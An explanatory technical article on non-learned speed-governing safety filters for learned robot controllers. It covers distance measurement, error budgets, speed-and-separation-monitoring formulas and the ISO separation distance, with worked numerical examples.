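# Speed-limiting safety layers around learned robot controllers

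## Learned controllers and the layer that limits their speed

A speed-limiting safety layer is control software that runs between a robot's learned controller and its motors. It lowers the robot's top speed as the distance to the nearest obstacle shrinks, down to zero if necessary. Engineers add the layer because the controller was trained on data, and nobody can list in advance every motion it will produce. The layer is not trained, and instead uses a formula written by a person, with a few numbers that someone else can check.

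*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) describes a task that shows why a speed-limiting layer is useful. A Franka FR3 robot arm must put two red blocks into a box while a person takes three green ones from the same table. The arm and the person must not collide. The blocks start in new places each time and the person's pace and movements vary, so the person's hand and the gripper can easily end up in the same part of the table.

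### What the learned policy produces

The sorting arm runs on a *learned policy*, a controller trained from demonstrations or by trial and error to turn sensor readings into motion commands. Römer's team trained a neural network to imitate 50 demonstrations of the task. The network takes joint angles and images from two cameras, one on the wrist and one with a view of the scene. It outputs small changes in joint angle and a setting for the gripper.

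The network is a *diffusion policy*, a design that Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Policy*. Each motion starts out as a list of random numbers. The network estimates, given the current camera images, how much of the list is noise; the software subtracts a share of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. With $O$ for the observation and $A^k$ for the action sequence with $k$ rounds still to go, one round is

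$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the trained network, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are scaling factors that the designers choose, and the last term is the fresh noise. *Vision-language-action models* take an instruction in ordinary language as a further input and build on a network that has already learned from images and text. Many of them also generate motion by refining noise. Römer and colleagues tried one, SmolVLA, which struggled with the sorting task, probably because the task demands precision.

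Some of the unpredictability comes from the random numbers, which can lead the policy to produce different motions for the same scene. In a block-pushing test, the policy of Chi and colleagues went round the block on the left in some runs and on the right in others. This may matter less in practice, since Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, report that trained diffusion policies rarely show much of this variety. An engineer could make runs repeatable by fixing the random numbers in advance, but would not learn how the network responds to a scene unlike its training data. Such *out of distribution* scenes are the harder problem, and a person's arm reaching across the table at an odd angle may be enough to create one.

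A proof that a camera-based learned controller is safe would have to cover every image the cameras could deliver, and no one has a usable description of that set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees for each family of methods. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error without a model of the robot's physics. Policies that imitate demonstrations can satisfy constraints, but only with extra safety margins or a step that projects their output onto permitted commands.

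Testing, for its part, yields frequencies. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, work out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Current systems are in that region. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, humanoid robots running Google DeepMind's newest model assembled car components with a 96% success rate, and a DeepMind director expected the last 4% to be difficult. A failed assembly is seldom an injury, but success rates also hide danger in the other direction. Without a safety layer, the policies of Römer and colleagues completed 79% of their tasks with people and broke the safety constraints in every single run, for 56% of the time on average. (To break a constraint here meant that a harmful contact was possible,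 which is a stricter test than whether one happened.)

These policies also react with a delay, because they output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future commands, and execute all or part of it before taking in a new observation. Lazzati and colleagues note that virtually all leading robot policies do this because it raises task performance. The sorting policy predicts 16 steps and executes 6, at 33 milliseconds each, so for about a fifth of a second the arm follows a plan based on an old observation. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses 1.6 metres per second as an example bound on the speed of a human body part. At that speed, a hand moves about 32 centimetres before the policy receives its next observation.

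### From the policy to the motors

Before the chunk reaches the motors, software in the sorting set-up converts it into a trajectory. The software first adds the joint-angle changes to the arm's present position to get a series of waypoints, then computes the fastest smooth trajectory through them that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This takes about 5 milliseconds. The result is the *nominal command*, the motion the policy would produce if no safety layer changed it.

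The next layer is the *safety filter*, a name for any layer that checks a nominal command and changes it if it would be unsafe. The filter of Römer and colleagues runs a thousand times a second, so it performs roughly 200 checks while the arm works through one chunk, each using fresh measurements of where the person is. It computes everywhere the arm and the person could reach in the next moments, which makes it more elaborate than a simple distance rule, but it has the same position in the chain. The filtered command then goes to the *tracking controller*, a lower-level controller that makes the motors follow the command by setting their torques.

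Since every command passes through the filter, the filter works the same way whatever produced the command. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a robot that runs the same filter behind a conventional route planner and behind a learned navigation policy. The planner needs the filter because the robot's cameras have blind spots along its sides, and the learned policy needs it because the policy may steer the robot close to a wall to leave the handler more room. The filter also depends on the tracking controller that carries out the commands. If the arm overshoots its command by two centimetres, a check on the command alone misses the overshoot, so Römer and colleagues assume a bound on the tracking error and enlarge the arm's computed reach to cover it.

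### Stop, slow or steer

If the person's hand comes between the gripper and the red block it is heading for, the layer can stop the arm. Factories have long stopped robots with a light curtain, a row of beams around the workspace that halts the machine as soon as someone crosses it. The sorting task could never be finished with a light curtain, because the person is inside the workspace the whole time.

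The layer can instead slow the arm without changing its path, which is called *path-consistent slowing*. A *speed governor* is a safety filter that does only this. It reduces speed by a fixed rule based on the distance to obstacles, and it never adds a motion of its own. A strict governor scales the whole command by one number, which keeps the direction the same. The guide dog's filter is almost a speed governor. It progressively cuts the forward velocity as the robot nears an obstacle in front, and sets it to zero at a critical distance. However, cutting only the forward part of a diagonal command also changes the robot's direction.

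The layer can also steer the robot instead of slowing it. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) describes a supervisor that follows the learned motion when possible, takes the robot around an obstacle when necessary, and returns it to the original path once the way is clear. The sorting arm would swing around the hand and might reach its block sooner than a slowed arm would, but it would also pass through positions that no demonstrator showed the policy.

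Industrial standards make a different distinction, based on whether the robot may touch a person. Under *speed and separation monitoring* (SSM), the robot slows and stops so that it never touches a person while moving. Thumm and colleagues note that, with continuous tracking of the person, formal versions of SSM let a robot keep working with someone only about 20 centimetres away. Under *power and force limiting* (PFL), the robot may touch a person as long as the force or energy of the contact stays below injury limits. The sorting task falls under SSM. When the same arm takes a block out of a person's hand, SSM would rule out the task, so Römer and colleagues switch to PFL and cap the impact energy at 0.265 joules if the hand can move freely and at 0.014 joules if the arm could trap it.

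### Distance, invariance and barriers

All of these layers need a number for "how close". The usual one is the *signed distance function* (SDF), which gives the distance from a point to the nearest obstacle surface and turns negative inside the obstacle. For a point $y$ and an obstacle region $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\mathrm{sd}_{\mathcal{A}}(y) = \mathrm{dist}(y, \mathcal{A}) - \mathrm{dist}(y, \text{everything outside } \mathcal{A}).$$

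The first term is zero inside the obstacle, and the second is zero outside it. The function's gradient points directly away from the obstacle almost everywhere, which helps a layer that steers, but a simple governor doesn't need this.

Distance alone is not enough to tell whether a robot is safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, notes that a distance constraint is purely geometric and ignores how fast the robot moves and how quickly it can brake. A gripper two centimetres from a hand and moving toward it at full speed has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. Control theorists therefore ask for *forward invariance*. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. A layer is safe in this sense when it keeps the robot inside a forward invariant set that contains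 no collisions. The gripper's state would lie outside that set, even though it has not yet hit the hand.

A *control barrier function* (CBF) is one tool for this. It is a function of the robot's state that is non-negative in safe states, and the filter permits only commands under which the function's value falls slowly enough to stay non-negative. The filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at each control step to find the permitted command closest to the nominal one. That command may well point in a different direction from the nominal one.

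### Why a fixed rule

Here, "non-learned" means that people choose the rule and its parameters, and that both stay fixed while the robot runs. A governor's parameters include the safety margin, the delay before braking starts, the deceleration of the brakes and the maximum expected speed of a person. Retraining the policy does not change these parameters. An engineer can measure the delay and the deceleration on the actual arm, and an inspector can dispute the margin.

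The policies themselves offer nothing comparable so far. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the company's robot models are designed to stop work when a person enters their operating area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's latest model also steers around hazards. NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* reports that, in the company's own evaluations, this raised safe task completion by large margins on average, 33% around obstacles and 43% around people.

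NVIDIA takes the opposite view. When it launched its Halos safety platform for robots in 2026, it wrote that traditional safety, which engineers built for structured environments, no longer works once robots leave their cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". NVIDIA sells the platform, so its claim deserves some skepticism, but it has merit where perception is concerned. A rule can't use the distance to a person until the system has detected them, and in a cluttered room that often requires a learned detector. A fixed rule is then only as dependable as the distance it receives. Thumm and colleagues got their distance measurements from a motion-tracking system with a stated bound on its error and delay, but few kitchens have such a system.

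A fixed rule can still be flawed. One industrial mode treats any contact as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 metres per second. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at that speed, and that the mode covers only blunt robot parts. But they could check the rule by reading it and comparing it with injury data, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

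### From repulsion to filters

Using distance to govern a robot's motion is a much older idea than learned policies. In the 1980s Oussama Khatib proposed artificial potential fields, in which the robot moves as though its goal attracted it and obstacles pushed it away. A well-known flaw of this steering method is that the pushes and pulls can cancel out and leave the robot stuck. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) adds the repulsion to the training reward of a learned policy. Higher repulsion settings kept the robot farther from obstacles but made its paths longer, and at the highest setting the policy never learned to reach the goal in 3 of 10 training runs. Nothing enforces the distance after training, and the paper describes its collision rates as measuring "safety under this reward rather than physical safety".

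Industrial safety systems stopped or slowed the robot. The first used light curtains, and later ones shrank the protected zone by accounting for the robot's braking time and a limit on human speed. By 2013, Zanchettin and Rocco had published a method for factories that kept the robot on its path while it braked. Control theorists meanwhile developed filters for controllers that learn, including barrier functions and "shields" that override a policy when it is about to do something unsafe. The two approaches have since been combined on robot arms. Earlier path-consistent filters for learned policies accepted only one goal position at a time and required the arm to come to rest there, so it had to either stop at every waypoint in a chunk or skip some. In 2025, Römer and colleagues removed this limitation by treating the whole chunk as one trajectory.

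A governor for the sorting arm would be far simpler than their filter or one built on a control barrier function. It would also have fewer options, since if a hand is in the way, it can only make the arm approach more slowly or wait. How does slowing near obstacles compare with a control barrier function in safety and in how much work the robot still gets done? And can a fixed limit guarantee anything when nobody can predict what the policy will command next?

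## Measuring the distance to obstacles

A speed governor sets the robot's speed limit from one measurement, the distance to the nearest obstacle. If that measurement is five centimetres too large, the limit is too high, and no later step corrects it.

### The signed distance function

The signed distance function $\varphi$, positive outside a body and negative inside it, can describe either the robot or an obstacle. *BR-MPPI* (Parwana, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the robot. This suits camera data because the software evaluates $\varphi$ at every point the camera measured and keeps the smallest value, without first reconstructing the obstacles' surfaces.

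For two whole bodies, a robot $R$ and an obstacle $O$, Ga and Choi (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Polygonal Signed Distance Functions for Real-Time Collision Avoidance*, use

$$\mathrm{sd}(R, O) = \mathrm{dist}(R, O) - \mathrm{pen}(R, O).$$

Here $\mathrm{dist}$ is the shortest shift that would bring the two into contact, and $\mathrm{pen}$ is the shortest shift that would pull them apart if they overlap. With several obstacles, the layer takes the smallest value.

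A speed limit relies on the distance function $\varphi$ having a slope of 1 almost everywhere. A step of one centimetre straight toward the nearest surface shortens the distance by one centimetre, and a step in any other direction shortens it by less. For any two points, $|\varphi(p) - \varphi(q)| \le \|p - q\|$, so the distance can't shrink faster than the relative speed of the robot and the obstacle. For a whole arm, this is the highest relative speed between any point on the arm and any point on the obstacle, since the elbow may swing toward a person while the gripper moves away. If the arm moves at up to 0.5 metres per second and a hand at up to 1.6, a gap of 30 centimetres takes at least 0.14 seconds to close.

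The function's gradient, which points away from the nearest surface, is undefined where two surface points tie for nearest. Suppose the gripper is midway between two walls of the sorting box. If it moves one millimetre left of the middle, the gradient points right, and if it moves one millimetre right of the middle, the gradient points left, even though the distance to the nearest wall is the same in both places.

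Sudden changes in the direction of the distance gradient matter a great deal to a layer that steers, because it pushes the robot along that gradient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized Deep Signed Distance Fields for Reactive Motion Generation*, simulated a two-armed robot that had to keep its arms off each other and off its body. When the controller took its direction from the closest of a set of spheres, the arms jittered because the direction jumped each time a different sphere became closest. The sum of squared joint accelerations was about 812, compared with 12 for a smooth distance function. A governor that scales the whole command uses only the distance, which doesn't jump when the closest sphere changes. A governor that limits only the speed *toward* the obstacle also needs the direction, so it should check every nearby obstacle, not just the closest.

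### The robot's shape

Engineers often replace the exact shape of an arm, a mesh of many small triangles, with spheres because the distance to a sphere is easy to compute. Suppose a link is a cylinder with a radius of 5 centimetres, and an engineer models it with spheres of the same radius whose centres are 10 centimetres apart. Halfway between two centres, the link's surface sticks out of the spheres by 2.1 centimetres, so the software can overestimate the distance by that much and let the arm hit an obstacle. Spheres with a radius of 7.1 centimetres would cover the link, but the software would then underestimate the distance by 2.1 centimetres beside each centre, which would keep the arm out of space it could safely use.

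Liu and colleagues' robot had 30 spheres. It succeeded in 81% of 1,000 reaching tasks and collided 49 times. Stronger repulsion eliminated the collisions but reduced the success rate to 38%. With the smooth distance function and a cautious setting, the robot also had no collisions and succeeded in 73% of the tasks.

A capsule, which is a line segment with a fixed radius around it, fits most arm links better than a row of spheres. The distance between two capsules is the distance between their segments minus the two radii. Ellipsoids can fit tapering links more closely, but the distance between two of them has no simple formula and takes several rounds of calculation. A crude simplification can be good enough for one task. Kumar, Arora and Sahin (2019), in *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays*, reduced an industrial arm to the centres of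 three ellipsoids. The distance they calculated to a person differed by about 9 millimetres from the distance between exact meshes. This and the errors below are root-mean-square values, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight. They tested only one pick-and-place task and one walking path.

Computing distances between exact shapes is also faster than often assumed, at least for a governor. Ga and Choi timed GJK and EPA, two established algorithms that find the closest points of two convex shapes or the depth of their overlap. For one robot position, the calculation took 0.014 milliseconds with one obstacle and 0.5 milliseconds with a hundred. Their own method, which runs on a graphics processor, took about 2 milliseconds in both cases. It was faster only when a planner had to check many future positions. For 15 positions and 100 obstacles, it took 2.2 milliseconds, while the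 older algorithms took 8.0. A governor checks only the present position. However, these tests used flat polygons, and an arm in three dimensions has several links to check.

### Where the obstacle data come from

For a stationary object such as a table or a wall, the layer can use a model measured beforehand. This takes no sensing time, and the model's error stays that of the original measurement as long as the object isn't moved. The layer needs a sensor to measure the distance to anything that moves.

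A depth camera covers a large part of the scene at once, typically 30 times a second, but it can't see anything outside its line of sight. In *Real-Time Collision Avoidance with Robot Distance Fields in a Task-Priority Framework*, Govoni, Cavuoto and colleagues (2026) fed data from depth cameras and laser scanners directly into the control loop of fixed and mobile arms, which avoided moving obstacles in real time. The error of a stereo depth camera grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a camera on the ceiling measures less accurately than one beside the table.

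Kumar and colleagues compared a flat laser scanner at the robot's base with sensors on the arm itself. The scanner's distance was wrong by 128 millimetres. The scanner measures from the fixed base instead of the moving arm, and it detects only a person's legs or lower torso. The researchers had to subtract 82 centimetres from each reading to allow for the arm's reach, so the robot got less work done. The scanner's figure comes from a simulated replay of the person's recorded movements, so a real scanner might do worse.

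The arm carried three rings of eight time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. They delivered readings 30 to 50 times a second, and their measurements were off by 63 millimetres. Each sensor covers an angle of 25 degrees, so eight evenly spaced sensors would leave 20-degree gaps. Half a metre from the arm, each gap is at least 17 centimetres wide, enough for a forearm. A later prototype had 16 sensors per ring, whose fields of view just overlap.

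Sensors on the arm also detect the arm itself and the table. Kumar's team simulated what each sensor should measure from these known objects and discarded every reading that matched the prediction to within three times the sensor's accuracy. This works well for the table, but it may also discard readings from a hand lying flat on the table.

### Stored grids and direct computation

The layer can compute each distance when it needs it, or divide the room into cells and store the distance at each cell's centre in advance, which makes lookups very fast. The slope of 1 also limits the error of a lookup, because the distances at a point and at its cell's centre differ by no more than the gap between them. For cells 5 centimetres wide, the error is at most 4.3 centimetres. Cells 1 centimetre wide reduce that limit to 0.9 centimetres, but increase the number of cells per cubic metre from 8,000 to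 a million.

Liu and colleagues note that such grids work well in static surroundings but take too long to update when obstacles move. A sensible approach is to use the grid for the room and compute the distance to people directly. Many mapping programs also cap the stored distance at a small value. A governor that reads such a map would act as if an obstacle were always close and keep the robot slow even in open space.

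### Learned distance functions

Some recent systems train a neural network to output the distance. The network computes this quickly and can represent obstacles that simple geometric shapes fit badly, such as a person reaching across a table. Using it also makes the safety layer partly learned, because the layer's fixed rule takes its input from the network.

Liu and colleagues trained their network on 10,000 human poses. They tested it in simulation by replaying the movements of a real person who shared a workspace with the robot and never made way for it. With the cautious setting, the robot collided in 27 of 1,000 runs, compared with 86 for a simpler controller that tracked only the person's hand. The improvement probably comes more from modelling the whole body than from learning. Somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the body's centre, the network's output shifts from the distance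 to the body's surface to the distance to its centre, which overestimates the gap if the person's arm is stretched out toward the robot. This may not affect a controller that reacts only at close range, but it could affect a governor that starts slowing the robot further out.

Parwana and colleagues made the most direct comparison of exact and learned distances. Their planner simulates many random command sequences and combines the best ones, under a condition borrowed from control barrier functions. They ran it with exact distances and then with distances from a network trained on the robot's shape, in 100 simulated trials for each of three robot models. Two of the models were the unicycle, a wheeled robot that drives in the direction it faces, and the dynamic unicycle, which also has to build up its speed.

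| Robot model | Distance function | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Exact | 87 | 0 | 13 | 38.8 ms |
| Unicycle | Learned | 84 | 11 | 5 | 18.5 ms |
| Dynamic unicycle | Exact | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 ms |
| Dynamic unicycle | Learned | 100 | 0 | 0 | 19.0 ms |
| Planar quadrotor | Exact | 98 | 0 | 2 | 52.2 ms |
| Planar quadrotor | Learned | 94 | 0 | 6 | 23.5 ms |

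The learned function more than halved the computing time. For the unicycle, it also raised the number of collisions from 0 to 11, but the success rate fell by only 3 points because fewer trials ran out of time. The researchers kept the settings they had tuned for exact distances, so new tuning might have prevented some of the collisions. But the robot's shape is about the easiest thing a network could learn, since it is fixed and the training data can cover it completely.

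Training also weakens the guarantee on the learned distance's slope. Parwana's team penalised the network whenever its slope differed from 1, which pushes the slope toward 1 but does not guarantee it. The learned distance can therefore change faster than anything in the scene moves.

For a rigid link, an engineer can account for much of the error in a learned distance function by comparing it with the exact function at a dense set of points and adding the largest error to the margin. The functions of Govoni and colleagues suit this test because they describe each link with polynomials instead of a network. The test becomes harder as the function takes more inputs. Michaux, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints*, trained a network to predict the distance from an obstacle to the entire volume that an arm sweeps through during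 a planned motion. This catches collisions that happen between two checks of the arm's position, but a test would have to cover every starting position, speed and planned motion. Testing a function that measures distances to people is even harder, because nobody can list all their postures. A governor that checks one position at a time gains little from the faster computation of a learned function, so the main reason to use one is to measure distances to people.

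### An error budget

The safety margin has to cover the errors that can make the true distance smaller than the measured one:

$$m = e_{\text{sensor}} + e_{\text{shape}} + \tau\, v_{\text{close}}$$

where $\tau$ is the delay and $v_{\text{close}}$ the highest closing speed. The layer subtracts $m$ from the measured distance to get the clearance, which the speed formula then uses.

In the sorting arm example, a hand approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves towards it at 0.5, so the gap closes at 2.1 metres per second. Kumar and colleagues allow 0.1 seconds for the sensors and the robot to react. Their error figures are averages, so the table below triples them. Tripling is a common convention for errors that follow a bell curve, but blind spots and sudden jumps in the readings don't follow one, so the result is an estimate, not an upper bound. The arm also holds a block that extends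 3 centimetres beyond the gripper and isn't included in the robot's model.

| Source of error | Sensors on the arm | Motion capture | Motion capture, delay of 0.03 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error, tripled | 18.9 cm | 2.7 cm | 2.7 cm |
| Shape error (held block) | 3.0 cm | 3.0 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Delay × closing speed | 21.0 cm | 21.0 cm | 6.3 cm |
| **Margin** | **42.9 cm** | **26.7 cm** | **12.0 cm** |

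The sensor figures include the error from reducing the arm to three points. The motion-capture figure is probably too low because the same system also supplied the reference distance, so its tracking error cancels out.

With a margin of 43 centimetres, the arm would stand still for much of the sorting task, because the person's hands are often closer than that. A better sensor alone would reduce the margin to 27 centimetres, most of which allows for delay. Slowing the arm has a limited effect, because the hand accounts for three quarters of the closing speed.

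An engineer must also count the delay only once. If the margin covers it, the reaction time in the speed formula should not include it. Otherwise, the same tenth of a second is counted twice and the speed limit is lower than necessary.

### Old, missing and hidden obstacles

A distance reading loses value as it ages, and the slope of 1 determines how quickly. If the last reading was $d_0$ and is now $t$ seconds old, the true distance to that obstacle is at least

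$$d_0 - v_{\text{close}}\, t.$$

A layer that uses this lower bound needs no separate rule for a broken sensor. If the last reading was 60 centimetres and no new one arrives, the bound reaches zero after 0.29 seconds, and by then the robot has stopped or is braking. The layer has to measure a reading's age from the moment the camera took the picture. If a detector takes 0.25 seconds to process an image and the layer measures age only from the end of processing, it fails to account for up to 53 centimetres of approach.

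Missing readings are more ambiguous than old ones. A time-of-flight sensor returns nothing when the space in front of it is empty, but it may also return nothing when a dark sleeve absorbs the light. The sensors Kumar and colleagues used reach 1.5 metres, so a missing reading proves at best that nothing reflective is within that range. Their software responds faster when danger rises than when it falls. When the distance grows, the software combines 30% of the new reading with 70% of the previous one. When the distance falls below the stopping threshold, it uses only the new reading. A single lost reading therefore doesn't release the robot to full speed, though a long series of them might.

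The lower bound also fails for obstacles that no sensor has detected yet. A hand that comes out from behind the sorting box can cut the measured distance from 80 centimetres to 20 between two camera images, even though the hand moved only a little. Michaux and colleagues point out that a planner can treat every hidden part of the scene as an obstacle. This is safe, but a camera at the side cannot see inside the box, so the arm could not put a block into it until another camera had imaged the inside.

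### Objects the robot holds or has to touch

When the gripper closes on a block, the software has to remove the block from the list of obstacles and add it to the robot's shape. If it leaves the block in the list, the measured distance drops to zero and the arm freezes. If it removes the block without adding it to the robot's shape, the arm can push the block into someone's hand while the log still shows a few centimetres of free space. *EXACT-MPPI* (2026) describes the robot's outline as a polygon that can include held objects, even if the result has notches. For outlines made only of right angles, it uses a set of rectangles, which is much faster to compute.

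The block the robot is about to pick up is harder to handle, because a governor that treats it as an obstacle will stop the gripper at the margin every time. The layer must therefore exempt that block from the limit. To do so, it must identify which block the robot is reaching for, but the sorting policy outputs only changes in joint angle. Methods that identify the target for vision-language-action models exist, but most rely on another learned model, and a mistake by that model removes the limit around the wrong object.

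Exempting a region around the block is the simplest solution but also the most dangerous, since the person may reach into the same region. It is safer to ignore only the measured points within the block's known outline, and only for the gripper's fingers, so that the limit still applies to the rest of the arm. But the outline needs an allowance for sensor error, and with an allowance of 2 centimetres, the system can also ignore the person's fingertip if it is resting on the block. A low speed cap during the final approach limits the harm if that happens.

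### How the faults appear in the logs

A useful log records the time of each measurement, the raw distance, the nearest obstacle, the part of the robot closest to it, and the speed before and after the governor. Engineers can use the log to check for bad readings, because the distance to an obstacle changes by at most as much as the robot and obstacle move relative to each other (a slope of 1). At 30 readings a second and a closing speed of 2.1 metres per second, that is at most 7 centimetres between readings. A larger change means that a reading is wrong or that a new obstacle has come into view.

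| Fault | Sign in the log |
|---|---|
| Frozen data | The distance stays exactly the same while the joints move |
| Longer delay than assumed | Near a fixed wall, the measured distance lags behind the one calculated from the joint angles |
| Lost readings | The distance jumps to the sensor's maximum range and back |
| Obstacle hidden until late | The distance drops by more than 7 cm at once and stays low |
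| Robot model too small | Contact force rises while the distance is still positive |
| Grid too coarse | The distance changes in steps instead of smoothly |
| Error in a learned function | The distance changes too fast, and does so again whenever the arm returns to the same position |
| Jumping gradient | The nearest obstacle alternates between two entries while the distance hardly changes |
| Arm detected as an obstacle | The robot slows at the same joint angles with nobody nearby |
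| Held object still listed as an obstacle | The distance drops to zero when the gripper closes |
| Target not exempted | The gripper stops at the same distance from the block on every attempt |
| Exemption too wide | Video shows a hand beside the block, but the log lists a more distant obstacle as nearest |

An obstacle that no sensor detects is missing from the distance readings. It shows up only in the contact forces or on video, so an engineer who wants to find such cases has to record contact forces and video as well.

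## Turning distance into a speed limit

A speed governor limits the robot to speeds from which it can stop within its clearance, which is the measured distance minus the safety margin. This limit depends on the reaction time $T$, the braking deceleration $a$ and, if the obstacle is a person, the speed $v_h$ at which the person approaches. The examples below use the settings for an industrial arm from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026): a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a margin of 0.25 metres and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s.

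That margin would also suit the sorting arm. Its error budget with sensors on the arm was 43 centimetres, but 21 of those covered delay, which now belongs in $T$, so 22 centimetres remain.

### Stopping short of a wall

Suppose the arm moves straight toward a wall at speed $v$ when the governor orders it to stop. During the reaction time it carries on at full speed and covers $vT$. It then brakes for $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/(2a)$. The sum is the stopping distance, and it has to fit within the clearance $c$:

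$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le c.$$

Multiplying by $2a$ turns this into a quadratic in $v$, and its positive root is the speed limit:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aT)^2 + 2ac} - aT.$$

One metre from the wall, the clearance is 0.75 metres and the limit is 1.60 m/s. The limit falls to 0.80 m/s half a metre from the wall and to zero at 0.25 metres.

If the gripper is more than about 3 centimetres inside the margin, the number under the formula's square root is negative, and many programming languages return "not a number". Every comparison with that value comes out false, so a line such as "if the speed is above the limit, brake" does not trigger the brake, even though the gripper is already inside the margin. The software should set the limit to zero whenever the clearance is zero or less.

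### Adding a person who approaches

A wall stays where it is while the arm brakes, but a person may keep coming until the arm has stopped, and covers $v_h(T + v/a)$ in that time. The condition becomes

$$v_h\left(T + \frac{v}{a}\right) + vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le c,$$

and solving it for $v$ gives

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2ac} - aT - v_h.$$

This is the classical speed limit for speed and separation monitoring (SSM). Parma and colleagues use it as their baseline. Their text introduces the formula with $v_h$ as a negative number, a sign error that could be dangerous to copy. With −1.6 in place of 1.6, the limit at one metre would be 3.76 m/s instead of 0.56.

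| Measured distance | Limit near a wall | Limit with a person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 m | 0.80 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 1.25 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 1.60 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| 1.50 m | 2.15 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| 2.00 m | 2.61 m/s | 1.41 m/s |

At one metre, the speed limit for a person is about a third of the limit for a wall. With a person, the limit reaches zero at 0.49 metres, because the person covers 24 centimetres during the reaction time and the margin adds 25. Inside that distance the arm doesn't move, but the person can still walk into it.

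### The protective separation distance

Industrial standards state the same relation the other way round. They take the speeds as given and calculate how much distance the robot must keep, the *protective separation distance*. The formula appeared in a technical specification known as ISO/TS 15066, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016). As *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains, it has since moved to Annex L of ISO 10218-2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to comply with it. The formula has six terms:

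$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

The table works them out for the arm at 0.56 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers until the robot has stopped | 60.1 cm |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot covers during its reaction time | 8.5 cm |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 6.4 cm |
| $C$ | Intrusion distance: how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | together 25 cm |
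| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | (in the 25 cm) |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | (in the 25 cm) |

The terms add up to one metre, the distance at which the speed limit is 0.56 m/s. The person's movement accounts for 60 centimetres and the robot's for only 15. Stronger brakes therefore help mainly by reducing how long the person can keep walking before the robot stops.

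For a light curtain, the intrusion distance depends on the spacing of the beams. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses $C = 8(d - 14)$ in millimetres, where $d$ is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects as small as 30 millimetres needs an intrusion distance of 128 millimetres, since a hand can slip partway between the beams. For a camera, an engineer has to measure how far a hand gets before the software detects it, because there is no such simple formula.

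The first three terms are integrals of speed over time in the original. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues, 2021) simplifies them by assuming constant speed before braking and constant deceleration afterwards. Its speed limit takes the stopping time $T_s$ as an input, although the stopping time depends on the speed. Using the longest stopping time the arm ever needs can make the limit too high. For example, if $T_s$ is 0.4 seconds, the time the arm needs to brake from 1 m/s, and the person stands still, the limit at zero clearance is 0.36 m/s. This happens because the calculation keeps applying the deceleration after the arm has stopped, as if the arm had started to reverse. Replacing $T_s$ with $v/a$ before solving, as in the derivation above, avoids the problem.

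### Where the inputs come from

Marvel and Norcross (2016) wrote guidance on this method for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. They assign the monitoring to an external observer system that integrators build into the robot's workcell, so the reaction time has to include that system's delays as well as the robot's own. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) include the scanner's response time, one cycle of the safety controller and the time the brakes take to engage.

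All of these numbers must be worst-case values. The table shows how the speed limit at one metre changes when a single input is wrong.

| Change | Limit at 1 m |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 m/s |
| Reaction time 0.25 s instead of 0.15 s | 0.36 m/s |
| Deceleration 1.25 m/s² instead of 2.5 | 0.33 m/s |
| Person approaches at 2.0 m/s instead of 1.6 | 0.43 m/s |
| Margin 0.35 m instead of 0.25 m | 0.46 m/s |

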